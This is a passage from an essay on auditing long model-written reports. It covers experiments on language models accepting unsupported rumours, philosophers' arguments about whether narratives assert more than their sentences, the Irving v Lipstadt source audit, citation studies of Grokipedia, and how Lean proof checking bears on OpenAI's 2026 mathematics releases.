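Another experiment tested whether the models had missed the relevant evidence. Giving them a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help. Adding an explanation of how those facts fitted together helped on all three kinds of evidence. When the researchers also supplied the conclusions that followed, the models made almost no mistakes on trials and tables. The models could follow the combined reasoning when it was written out, but they often failed to do it themselves. An auditor who gives a model the right pages of a report may therefore still need to tell it which relation between them to check.

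A single author, who could see the intended mistake in each new claim, checked that the claims were false and discarded about 15 percent of them, mostly because they were ambiguous. Some ambiguous claims may remain, and a model that accepted one wouldn't clearly be wrong.

### Truthful posts and unsupported rumours

In the previous test, models had to find a mistake in a claim. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested whether models would supply a missing link themselves. They gave 14 models short feeds of posts about real news events. Each post was consistent with the record, and none presented the rumour being tested as established fact. Each model first reported what it thought the feed showed, then judged whether the feed supported the rumour.

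Across 1,090 rumours from six events, the commercial models accepted an average of 74.4 percent and the open-weight models 70.3 percent. In one example, posts said a police officer was present when the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* began, and later that he had died. A model concluded that he was the first victim. In another, posts about the siege of a Sydney café mentioned 13 people, and a model took this as the number of hostages.

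Some of the rumours had been neither confirmed nor refuted, so a model that accepted one may have happened to be right. Its error was treating the posts as sufficient support. Many of the models were also confident. For 56 of the 84 combinations of model and event, in at least half of all runs the model rated its confidence in its own account of the feed at 0.8 or higher and then accepted the rumour.

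Further review helped little. Hu and colleagues ran each model five times on every feed and took a majority vote, which still accepted 59.6 to 75.0 percent of rumours, depending on the group of models. A separate judge that read the feed and all five reports accepted 57.7 to 69.5 percent. The five reports all relied on the same posts, so their agreement added no evidence about the missing link. An auditor who asks several models to review one report may be falsely reassured in the same way.

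These rates probably overstate the problem for the best current models. The commercial models were from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku families, the open-weight models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the judge had 14 billion. But a lack of reasoning doesn't seem to be the only cause, since asking two of the small models to reason step by step made them accept a larger share of the rumours.

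An auditor also could not identify a misleading feed by how strongly its posts influence a model. Hu and colleagues measured how much each post changed a model's belief in the claim when the model read that post alone. They found similar patterns in misleading feeds and in feeds that did establish their conclusions.

One monitor checks whether a claim has direct support. For each post in a feed, a model decides whether that post, if accurate, would establish the claim on its own. When the feed strongly suggests a claim that no single post establishes, the monitor warns the model reading the feed, which can also answer "uncertain". For example, posts about delayed flights and crowded terminals may suggest that an airport has closed, but only something like an official notice would establish it.

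The monitor raised accuracy in all four models tested, by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with real names and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on feeds with fictional ones. But much of the gain may come from general caution. The test had 158 rumours and 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as a correct answer to a rumour, so a model that never accepted a claim would have scored 66 percent. The best score with the monitor was 76.8 percent. On the feeds with real names, the monitor found direct support more often for true claims (38.8 percent of feeds) than for rumours (6.3 percent), but it found none for most of the true claims.

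Long reports would make this worse, because their conclusions usually depend on several statements together. In the town report, pages 4 and 31 together establish that most residents left before the factory closed. Neither page establishes this alone, so the monitor would treat this correct conclusion the same way as the false one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a later version could identify a conclusion's premises, link each to its source and check whether the conclusion follows from them.

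### What comparing statements can repair

Comparing statements two at a time can reveal mistakes about the order of events and about who or what a name refers to. Comparing the town report's closure date with its census table would show that most residents had left before the closure. Comparing two sentences that mention "Ann Reed" would test whether the name means the same person in both. A report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, but a program can avoid most of these comparisons by sorting the dated events and grouping the claims about each name.

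These comparisons work only if the extracted claims still contain the dates and names. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a language model to fill in unclear names and missing relations before checking, but the model could add a relation that the original writer never intended.

An auditor can check unstated links by stating them as claims. Chan and colleagues propose asking a model which conclusions readers are likely to draw from a statement, and checking those conclusions too. For the town report, one such conclusion would be that most people left after March 1994, which the census table refutes. Chan and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that a model may suggest irrelevant conclusions or ones that no reader would draw.

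Some contradictions appear only among three or more statements. Suppose a report says that a council spent $10 million in total, $6 million of it on roads and $5 million on schools. Any two of these figures could be correct, but not all three. The 200 claims in the town report form more than 1.3 million groups of three, so an auditor needs some idea of which claims to check together. Arithmetic is the easiest case to automate. *SoK* describes a system that checked financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 incorrect ones, while the methods compared with it accepted between 6 and 92.

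Auditors cannot find omissions by checking a text only against itself. A review that describes four successful drug trials and omits six failed ones would read the same if the failed trials had never taken place. The auditor needs a separate list of what the text should contain. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues measure coverage by comparing a text's claims with the aspects of the subject that a reader would expect it to discuss. If a model writes the list, the list may have the same omissions as the text.

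A public registry can show an auditor which drug trials a report might have left out, because researchers often register a trial before they know its result. Nobody keeps a register of everything that might have emptied a town, so an auditor of the town report would have to ask someone who knows the town or the period what the report is missing.

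## Historical narratives and the checking of their sources

Decades before automated fact-checking, philosophers of history were debating whether a narrative asserts more than its individual sentences do, and so could be false even if every sentence were true. If it does, an auditor who has confirmed every sentence still needs a way to judge what the narrative asserts as a whole.

### Two accounts of one closure

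Suppose that two histories describe the end of the mill town's factory.

> The owner bought no new machines after 1986. Foreign competitors cut their prices in 1992, and the factory closed in 1994. The workers had won a 10 percent raise in 1990.

> The workers won a 10 percent raise in 1990. Foreign competitors cut their prices in 1992, and the factory closed in 1994. The owner had bought no new machines since 1986.

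The two accounts contain the same facts, all true. Readers of the first will tend to blame the owner and readers of the second the workers, although neither account includes a claim about who was to blame.

### Mink and Ankersmit

Louis Mink's *Narrative Form as a Cognitive Instrument* (1978) contains the argument that most later writers accept or attack. It has four premises:

1. If a text were only a conjunction, meaning a set of sentences joined by "and", it would be true exactly when every sentence in it was true.
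2. A conjunction is a good model of a chronicle, in which the only link between events is "and then". A narrative relates events in many other ways, for example as causes and effects, or as plans and their defeat.
3. A historical narrative claims that this whole combination of relations represents the past, in addition to what each sentence claims.
4. Evidence can settle disputes about facts and about single relations between facts. It can't settle which combination is right, because one event can belong to several stories and historians have no rules for constructing a narrative.

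Mink concludes that there is no accepted procedure for defending a historical narrative's claim to truth. Historians can still use evidence to determine whether single factual statements are true, so he doesn't conclude that any narrative is as good as another.

The essay makes two further points that matter to an auditor. First, narratives do not add up as chronicles do. Chronicles of the 1980s and the 1990s make one longer chronicle, but when a historian joins two narratives, the end of the first becomes a middle, and the events that led to it may take on a different significance. Approving each chapter separately is therefore not enough to approve the book. Second, history has no smallest events. A war consists of battles, and battles consist of the actions of units and individuals. The French Revolution may be a single event in one story and far too complicated for a single description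 in another. A program that extracts atomic claims has to choose a level of description, and on Mink's view only a particular story makes one level the right one.

The first three premises fit the two accounts of the factory well, but the fourth seems too strong for them. Suppose the company's books show that the factory would have lost money even at the old wages, but that new machines would have kept it profitable. That evidence favours the first account. Mink could answer that he accepts that evidence can settle a single causal relation, as the books do here, but that a long history combines hundreds. Even so, an auditor can rule out some stories by testing the relations they most depend on.

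In *Narrative Logic* (1981), Frank Ankersmit reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a history whose sentences are put in an arbitrary order, with pronouns and words such as "then" adjusted so that each sentence stays true. This keeps the dates of the events, whereas the reordering experiments in the previous section changed the order of the events themselves. If a history were only a conjunction of its sentences, nobody would have a reason to prefer the original to the shuffled text.

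A defender of the conjunction view may answer that shuffling destroys nothing, because a reader could restore the original order. Ankersmit replies that the sentences allow either several satisfactory orders or only one. If they allow several, so did the original, and nobody could claim to understand a history without first trying every permutation of it, which is absurd. If they allow only one, the original had something that the shuffled texts lack. Defining a history as a conjunction *in the right order* doesn't help either, because the sentences don't contain the rule for ordering them. To state that rule, one would have to say what kind of passage must come before or after another, and such a sequence is already a story with fewer details.

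Ankersmit also considered and rejected the kind of score that fact-checking programs now compute, the percentage of a history's statements that are true. This score avoids the excessive harshness of a strict conjunction, which is false if one statement among thousands is false. But Ankersmit imagines two histories of seventeenth-century natural law. One recognises that this body of thought was Stoic in character, which he takes to be the central fact, but makes a mistake about the philosopher Grotius. The other describes Grotius correctly but misses the Stoicism. The second history scores higher, although the first is better. Weighting statements by importance would correct this case, but truth and importance can still conflict, and no third standard decides between them. Readers also can't supply the weights in advance, because they usually read a history to learn what was important.

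The accounts of the factory differ only in the order of their sentences and in small adjustments such as "had won", but this is enough to shift the blame, as the shuffling argument predicts. However, an auditor can write down what the order implies, for instance that the factory closed because the owner didn't invest. Once the auditor adds that sentence to the first account and a sentence about wages to the second, the accounts make different claims, and evidence can help decide between them.

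Ankersmit prefers not to call histories true or false, but he makes an exception for law and ethics, based on an example from the philosopher J. L. Gorman. Gorman wrote two short biographies of William Joyce, who broadcast Nazi propaganda to Britain as "Lord Haw-Haw" and whom Britain hanged for treason. Both consist entirely of true statements, but one suggests that the court condemned Joyce unjustly and the other that he deserved to hang. Gorman called the two biographies incompatible, while Ankersmit argues that only their verdicts are. In law, a judge has a stock of standard cases, each of which raises particular questions, and we can reasonably call an account true if it answers them correctly. A tribunal deciding whether the factory's owner had broken a duty to maintain the plant could test both accounts against such questions. An auditor who starts with a definite question can do much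 the same.

### Replies from Carroll, Carr and Kuukkanen

In *Interpretation, History, and Narrative*, Noël Carroll (2001) opposes the view that a history's plot is a fictional element that readers should judge largely by literary standards. He finds this view partly in Mink and most fully in the historian Hayden White. In passages that Derek Matravers (2022) quotes in *Non-Fictions and Narrative Truths*, Carroll replies that historians invent narratives as forms of representation, but that they can still give accurate information about causes, background conditions, people's deliberations and the actions that followed. On this view, whether the lack of new machines caused the closure is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to find out.

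Carroll also thinks there are rational standards for selecting events. A history should include the events that earlier research has found relevant, so an account of the outbreak of the American Revolution that omits the debates over taxation is inadequate. This standard would count against a third account of the factory that never mentioned the machines. It can't be used to choose between the two accounts above, since both include the same events.

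Matravers accepts most of this reply. He agrees that disputes over causes, turning points and even where an event began can be disputes about the event itself. But he argues that two adequate histories can still leave readers with very different impressions. His example is Richard Attenborough's film *Gandhi* (1982), which includes the salt march and Gandhi's attempts to prevent violence between Hindus and Muslims, but omits his contemptuous remarks about Black South Africans. Critics can accept every incident in the film as accurate and still disagree about which incidents a portrait of Gandhi should include.

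The philosopher David Carr goes further than Carroll, arguing in 1986 that narrative structure "inheres in the events themselves", because people already see their own actions somewhat as a storyteller would. Suppose the board's minutes show that in 1986 the owner decided to run the factory down and then close it. The first account would then follow a sequence that the owner had planned, and the historian would have discovered it rather than invented it. Chiel van den Akker (2025), in *Knowledge and Narrative*, objects that a narrator can understand actions in terms of their later consequences, but the people acting can't, because those consequences haven't happened yet. If the owner had no such plan, nobody in 1986 could have seen the purchasing policy as the first step towards a closure in 1994. Carr's reply therefore works best for plans that succeeded, and much of history consists of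 results that nobody intended.

Jouni-Matti Kuukkanen's *Postnarrativist Philosophy of Historiography* (2015) offers an auditor more practical help. According to Paul Roth's *Back to the Future* (2016), Kuukkanen agrees with Mink and Ankersmit that a history has a unifying thesis, which the whole work explains and supports. But he holds that writing history is a rational practice, and that readers can assess how well a historian has argued for the thesis. The first account's thesis would be that the factory closed mainly because its owner didn't invest. The auditor would ask whether the evidence supports this better than it supports the rival thesis about wages, and would check the company's books to find out.

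Kuukkanen thinks that many historical theses are neither true nor false, and that readers should judge them by how well the historian has justified them. Critics object that it is unclear what it would mean to justify such a claim. This objection is weak against a causal thesis like the one about the factory, but stronger against the thesis that some century was an age of decline. Roth argues that Kuukkanen's starting point seems to require holism, here the view that a history has its meaning only as a whole, even though Kuukkanen rejects it. That starting point echoes Mink's view that a history's conclusions can't be detached from the whole work. In an unpublished piece that Roth quotes, Mink concluded that "historians must read each other's books", whereas scientists can note one another's results.

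An auditor who accepts Mink's remark can still save some work by stating the thesis and the best rival thesis that the same facts allow. Comparing the two shows which pages the choice between them depends on, and the auditor can check those pages against their sources much more carefully than the others.

### Irving v Penguin Books and Lipstadt

An English libel trial in 2000 led to an unusually thorough audit of this kind. David Irving, the author of *Hitler's War*, had sued Penguin Books and the historian Deborah Lipstadt over her book *Denying the Holocaust*. According to Mr Justice Gray's *Trial Judgement* (2000), Irving complained that passages in the book accused him of being a Nazi apologist who distorted facts and manipulated documents. The encyclopedia entry *Irving V. Lipstadt* explains that English law required the defendants to prove that what they had published was true. The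 court therefore had to decide whether Irving had misrepresented the evidence for his history of the war, without having to establish the one true history. This is the kind of definite question that Ankersmit's exception calls for.

The historian Richard Evans examined Irving's methods for the defence with two research assistants. They couldn't check everything Irving had published in more than thirty years, so they concentrated on critical steps in his argument, the episodes in which he cited documents to defend Hitler. For each episode, they compared what Irving had written with the original documents he cited. They looked for mistranslations, omitted passages, and other evidence that he had known about and ignored.

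One of these documents was the telephone log of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS. Irving had used an entry for 30 November 1941 to claim that Hitler had ordered that the Jews not be killed. The entry concerns a single trainload of Jews from Berlin, and it does not record the instruction as coming from Hitler. Nobody could have discovered this from Irving's text alone. Confirming that the log existed and contained the words "no liquidation" would not have been enough either, because Irving had claimed more than those words supported.

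The Independent reported in *Racist. Anti-Semite. Holocaust denier. How history will judge David Irving* that the judge examined nearly 20 alleged distortions. He found that Irving had misrepresented Hitler's role in the Munich putsch of 1923, played down Hitler's part in the Kristallnacht attacks on Jews in 1938, and wrongly portrayed him as a friend of the Jews until 1943. Irving said that any distortions were genuine errors.

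Any one of these episodes might have been an honest mistake, and the judge acknowledged that historians do misread documents. But he had seen no case in which Irving's mistakes made Hitler look worse, and he reasoned that honest mistakes would not have been so consistent. His judgment, quoted in the Irving Trial Archive's *Irving v Penguin Books & Lipstadt*, found that Irving had "persistently and deliberately misrepresented and manipulated historical evidence". In 2001 the Court of Appeal refused Irving permission to appeal.

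### Why the direction of errors matters

A small calculation shows how much the judge's reasoning adds. Suppose that a careless but fair author is equally likely to make a mistake in either direction, while a slanted author's mistakes favour the preferred side 90 percent of the time. A single mistake in favour of that side is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the slanted author as from the fair one, which is weak evidence. If ten independent mistakes all favour the same side, the ratio is

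(0.9/0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 357

An auditor who initially sees a 10 percent chance of slant should raise that estimate to about 17 percent after one such mistake and about 98 percent after ten. The direction of the errors is a property of the whole argument and can't be seen in any single error.

The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If all ten came from misreading two documents, they would count as roughly two mistakes, and the ratio would be only 1.8² = 3.24. The calculation also assumes that the auditor looked equally hard for mistakes in both directions. Evans's team was working for the defence and had chosen passages that defended Hitler, where mistakes in his favour were most likely to turn up. The trial partly compensated for this, since Irving represented himself and had a strong reason to point out mistakes in the other direction. An auditor with no opponent should also check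 some passages that count against the text's conclusion and record the errors found there.

A model could make one-sided errors unintentionally, because its sources lean one way or because it falls back on the most familiar explanation, such as that people leave a town when its factory closes. A court deciding whether someone is dishonest has to distinguish these causes from intent, but an auditor often doesn't need to. In either case, the mistakes in the unchecked pages probably lean the same way, so they will add up instead of cancelling out. This removes much of the reason to trust those pages, although the conclusion may still be true.

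The town report would pass an audit like this one, because its citations are all accurate and the auditor would find no errors to count. The auditor could try counting omissions and choices of emphasis instead, and check whether they too favour one conclusion. But people usually agree more easily on whether a document says what an author claims than on whether a history should have mentioned something.

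### What the audit cost

Evans and his assistants worked for well over a year. Irving issued his writ in September 1996, and the 335-page judgment came in April 2000. The trial took 32 days and drew on six expert reports, according to the Irving Trial Archive. Tracing sources was only part of this work, since the court also had to consider whether Irving was a Holocaust denier and a racist. Still, the work covered fewer than 20 episodes from one author's books. The defendants paid for such careful checking because they would have lost the case without it, and few readers of a model-written history will have as strong a reason to check its sources.

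Models could reduce the work of checking by finding and translating cited documents. They would have more trouble with unpublished papers in archives, and they would have to read far enough around a quotation to notice what the author had left out. Choosing which episodes to check may take the most work, because it requires knowing both the text and the subject well enough to see what the conclusion depends on.

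### Measurements of model-written encyclopedias

In 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok model. Researchers have begun to compare it with Wikipedia, which volunteers write. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia relied heavily on Wikipedia at its first release, but that some articles differed notably in content, framing and tone. Grokipedia's articles were much longer and had many more citations, to both good and poor sources.

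*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the sources that Wikipedia and Grokipedia cite. It compared 1,000 matched pairs of heavily revised articles, and later another 200 pairs, collected in September 2026, on subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important. In both sets, academic and news sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's, while each of the other six categories made up a larger share. Grokipedia's academic share was lower in 69 percent of the first set of pairs and 88 percent of the second. Because the two sets agree, the result is less likely to come from an unusual choice of articles.

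Grokipedia also had fewer citations per 1,000 words in both sets, though it could still have more citations in total. For example, an article three times as long as its counterpart, with twice as many citations, has a third fewer per 1,000 words. Much of the additional text may therefore have no source for an auditor to trace.

These results describe where the articles' information comes from and give an auditor some idea of where to look first. They don't show whether the articles represent their sources accurately, since a writer can misuse an academic paper or report a blog post faithfully. *What did Elon change?* suggests, as a next step, rating how well each citation supports its claim. It also warns that its method can miss small changes in wording, such as a single word that changes how an event is interpreted.

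Neither study tests whether an article as a whole supports its account of events. The matched pairs would be a good place to start, because each provides two accounts of the same subject. A researcher could choose historical articles whose explanations differ, trace the citations behind each explanation, and record which side each discrepancy favours. The existing measurements could miss even a large difference of this kind. If the two encyclopedias described a factory's closure with the same facts and sources, but one blamed the owner and the other the workers, their citation profiles would be identical and their wording nearly identical.

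## Why a formal proof can be checked line by line

In Mink's view, historians have to read each other's books because a history's conclusions depend on the whole of it. Formal proofs are at the opposite extreme. A *formal proof* is a list of statements in an artificial language, in which every line is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The proof is valid exactly when each step is, so someone can check its validity by comparing every line with its rule and the earlier lines it cites, without understanding the subject.

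### A four-line derivation

The town report's false conclusion can serve as an example. Let *F* stand for "the factory closed in March 1994" and *C* for "the closure emptied the town". The arrow means "if … then", and ∧ means "and".

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *F* → *C* | Assumption |
| 2 | *F* | Assumption |
| 3 | *C* | Lines 1 and 2: from "if A then B" and "A", infer "B" |
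| 4 | *F* ∧ *C* | Lines 2 and 3: join two earlier lines with "and" |

To check line 3, a reader only needs to compare its form with the forms of lines 1 and 2. The rest of the proof can't affect the result. When applied to true statements, each rule produces only true statements, so if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 is true, and then line 4 is too. The same reasoning works for a proof with a million lines.

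Proof checkers make these comparisons by computer. One of them, Lean, began in 2013 as Leonardo de Moura's project at Microsoft for proving that code is correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). In Lean, the derivation fits on one line:

`theorem town (F C : Prop) (h1 : F → C) (h2 : F) : F ∧ C := ⟨h2, h1 h2⟩`

The names `h1` and `h2` label the two assumptions. The statement to prove comes just before `:=`, and the proof comes after it. Lean's kernel, the small program that determines whether a proof is accepted, treats a proof of *F* → *C* as a function that turns any proof of *F* into a proof of *C*. When it reaches `h1 h2`, it checks that `h1` takes proofs of *F* and that `h2` is one, so the result is a proof of *C*. It then pairs `h2` with this result to get a proof of *F* ∧ *C*, checks that this matches the statement, and accepts the theorem. The kernel would have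 rejected a proof containing `h2 h1` instead, because `h2` isn't a function.

The kernel checks only the finished proof, so its result is the same even if a language model made thousands of failed attempts first or cannot correctly explain why the proof works.

### What a reader still has to check

The kernel has accepted a proof of a false claim, that the closure emptied the town. The fault is in line 1, where the town report's warrant is written as an assumption, and the kernel doesn't test assumptions. In mathematics this is usually a small problem, because Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and most proofs use the same few. Authors can also leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", but a reader can search for it. When OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the "sorry" count was zero.

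Checking the statement takes more judgement, because its definitions may not mean what they seem to. Suppose a formal version of the town report subtracts the later census count from the earlier one, using Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). These have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero. If the town grew from 5,000 people to 5,500, the kernel would accept a proof that the difference was 0, and a careless reader would conclude that the population hadn't changed.

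Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* also warns that the existence of Lean proofs for the August results doesn't mean the results prove what they are supposed to. The kernel also doesn't test whether a theorem is new. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, and that mathematicians found the result less novel than it had first appeared.

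### Finding an error from a few random bits

In principle, a checker doesn't have to read every line. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues completed the proof of the *probabilistically checkable proof theorem*, or PCP theorem. It shows that an author can convert any formal proof into a longer, encoded version that a checker can test by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A valid proof always passes. If the statement has no valid proof of the agreed length, any text the author submits will fail at least half the time. The chance that such a text passes 20 independent tests is less than one in a million.

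The encoding spreads an error throughout the text. Suppose we write 0 for each valid line of a four-line proof and 1 for each invalid one. If only line 3 is invalid, the unencoded list is 0010, and a checker that reads one random entry has a 25 percent chance of finding the error. With a million lines, the chance would be one in a million.

Now suppose we make a table with an entry for each of the 16 possible selections of lines, including the empty one. An entry is 1 if its selection contains an odd number of invalid lines, and 0 otherwise. Line 3 is in 8 of the 16 selections, so half the entries are 1. Half the entries would also be 1 for a proof with a million lines, whether one line or a thousand were invalid.

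An author could cheat by filling this table with zeros. In one type of real encoding, the table instead contains combinations of the proof's symbols, so the checker can compute a random combination of the step checks from a few entries. The checker uses further random tests to confirm that the entries are consistent. A table of every selection would also be far too long for any sizable proof, and much of the difficulty of proving the theorem was finding encodings of manageable length.

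Ordinary prose has no such encoding. A program could certainly encode the letters of the town report so that changing one letter would alter much of the encoded text. But the fault in the report is an inference that doesn't hold, and to spread that fault, the program would first need a rule for deciding whether the inference holds. In the report as written, the fault affects only the relation between pages 4 and 31, and someone who reads two of the forty pages at random has a 1 in 780 chance of choosing both. (Debate between models, a later subject, also aims to let a judge check only a few steps, but relies on an opponent to find them.)

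The PCP theorem has had little effect on how mathematicians check proofs, because a computer can usually check every line.

### Proofs too long to survey

Long before language models wrote proofs, philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which computers took more than 1,000 hours to check.

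Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Earlier proofs had been *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician could look them over and verify them. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one, so belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that computers are reliable, much as belief in a physical theory depends on experiments. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who trust a genius named Simon so completely that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought we had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but that ours were still empirical.

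Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that being surveyable isn't part of what makes it a proof. On his view, Appel and Haken had changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out the same year that long hand calculations also depend on evidence that the person calculating is reliable.

The Martian story fits a model's prose proof better than it fits a proof in Lean. Accepting forty pages of mathematics because a capable model wrote them means trusting the model as the Martians trusted Simon. A reader who accepts a Lean proof relies instead on a small proof-checking kernel that many people have examined, and can run a second checker if in doubt. Georges Gonthier gave the four-colour theorem this kind of support in 2005, when he completed a version of the proof that the checker Coq accepts.

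Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different criticism of formal proof in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to accept a theorem because colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another, simplify it, and use the result in other work, where mistakes would tend to show up. Even in mathematics, only a few theorems get this scrutiny. They cited Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, most of which their colleagues ignored. They expected proofs that computer programs are correct to get even less scrutiny, because they are long and tedious to read.

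Proof checkers have largely resolved this complaint for a proof's steps, which nobody has to read. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also observed that a formal proof can't show whether a formal specification matches what people informally wanted. No checker has removed that difficulty, which applies to theorems as well as programs.

O. Bradley Bassler's *The Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (2006) distinguishes two abilities that Tymoczko's argument treats as one. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can follow each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp how the whole proof works. A proof checker can substitute for following each step, but running it for longer won't give anyone a grasp of the whole. An expert may understand a proof's strategy without being able to confirm all its calculations, which is roughly what happened to the referees of the Kepler conjecture proof.

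### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 percent of space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, which he had completed with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. It had about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees. After about four years, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct, but could not certify all the computer calculations and had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005.

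Hales was not satisfied with 99 percent. In 2003 he began a project called Flyspeck to write a formal proof, and he and his collaborators finished it in 2014 with the proof checkers HOL Light and Isabelle. A reader who trusts those checkers now has very little left to compare with Kepler's conjecture. The formal theorem concerns any set of points at least 2 apart, which are the centres of balls of radius 1. For some constant *c*, and every *r* of at least 1, the number of these points within distance *r* of the origin is at most

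π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

Since π/√18 is about 0.74 and the second term matters less as *r* grows, a mathematician can confirm in minutes that this is the right statement, whereas the referees had spent years on the proof.

However, the formal proof does not follow the 1998 manuscript, because Hales reorganised the argument to make it easier to formalise. In 2010 he and his colleagues also published a list of errors in the original. Flyspeck therefore confirmed the theorem but not the text that the referees had read. That is enough for most purposes, but someone who wanted to reuse a lemma from the original papers would still have to check it.

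### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Flyspeck took eleven years, but models can now formalise some long proofs in hours. When they don't formalise a proof, its reader is in a worse position than Hales's referees were. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which describes the company's attempts at ten research problems set by experts, acknowledges that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

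On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released far more material than experts could review quickly. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions formalisations of "many of the proofs" and promises more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results were formalised. If each problem has one main result, about 156 were formalised and 216 were not.

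One of the most surprising results has been formalised. It is a new theorem that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the paper proving the theorem has 199 pages but the formal statement has only nine lines. It uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, so there is little room for a misleading definition. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

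Other results are less secure, including one on whether an algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, its 62-page proof depends on two other new results in the release, and neither had independent confirmation when they wrote. If either is wrong, the proof fails, even if its own 62 pages contain no mistake.

An error did spread in this way within a day of the release. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is unsurprising, since a step with the wrong sign would normally fail when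 someone tried to formalise it.

It's unclear how much of this was independent checking. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, whereas Infobae says outside experts detected the error behind the withdrawals. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the release, but they are only what people found in the first day, so the true error rate could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the proofs without Lean verification.

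Experts have been slow to get through the rest, partly because there is so much of it. The guide to the abstracts alone is about 40 pages long. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who works with Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described a similar situation, with hundreds of theorems and few people who have time to read them.

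Someone also needs to check that the formal statements in the formalised manuscripts match the original problems. As of 10 October, Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed this. The check should take far less time than reading the proofs, but the checker must know the problem well and, for some statements, understand a long chain of definitions.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code

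The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can break down. Its official description of the problem lists four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them is enough. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D. It describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under a smooth external force, reaches speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

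The word "smooth" shows why a person needs to read the formal statement. An infinite force could easily produce an infinite speed, so if the Lean statement had allowed the force to grow without limit, the kernel would have accepted an uninteresting theorem.

The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can run the Lean proof instead of taking OpenAI's word for the mathematics. This helps only if somebody does the check carefully. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) had found no announcement by 20 September that an outsider had compiled the code in a clean environment, audited its axioms, and confirmed that the statements were Clay's C and D.

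*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the code with the written paper and found that the code often puts stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper do. One example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6.

If a lemma in the code assumes more than its counterpart in the paper, the kernel has verified a weaker lemma. The final theorem can still be correct, because the kernel also checks that the extra assumptions hold wherever the code uses the lemma. But the kernel has not verified the paper's stronger version, so a mathematician who reuses that version may be relying on a false lemma.

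Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led a study of the mismatch, believes that the Lean code does contain a solution, although not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The claim therefore looks probably correct, but the Lean certificate does not establish that the 166-page paper is right. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) also thought the claim was probably correct, but they found the paper very hard to learn from.

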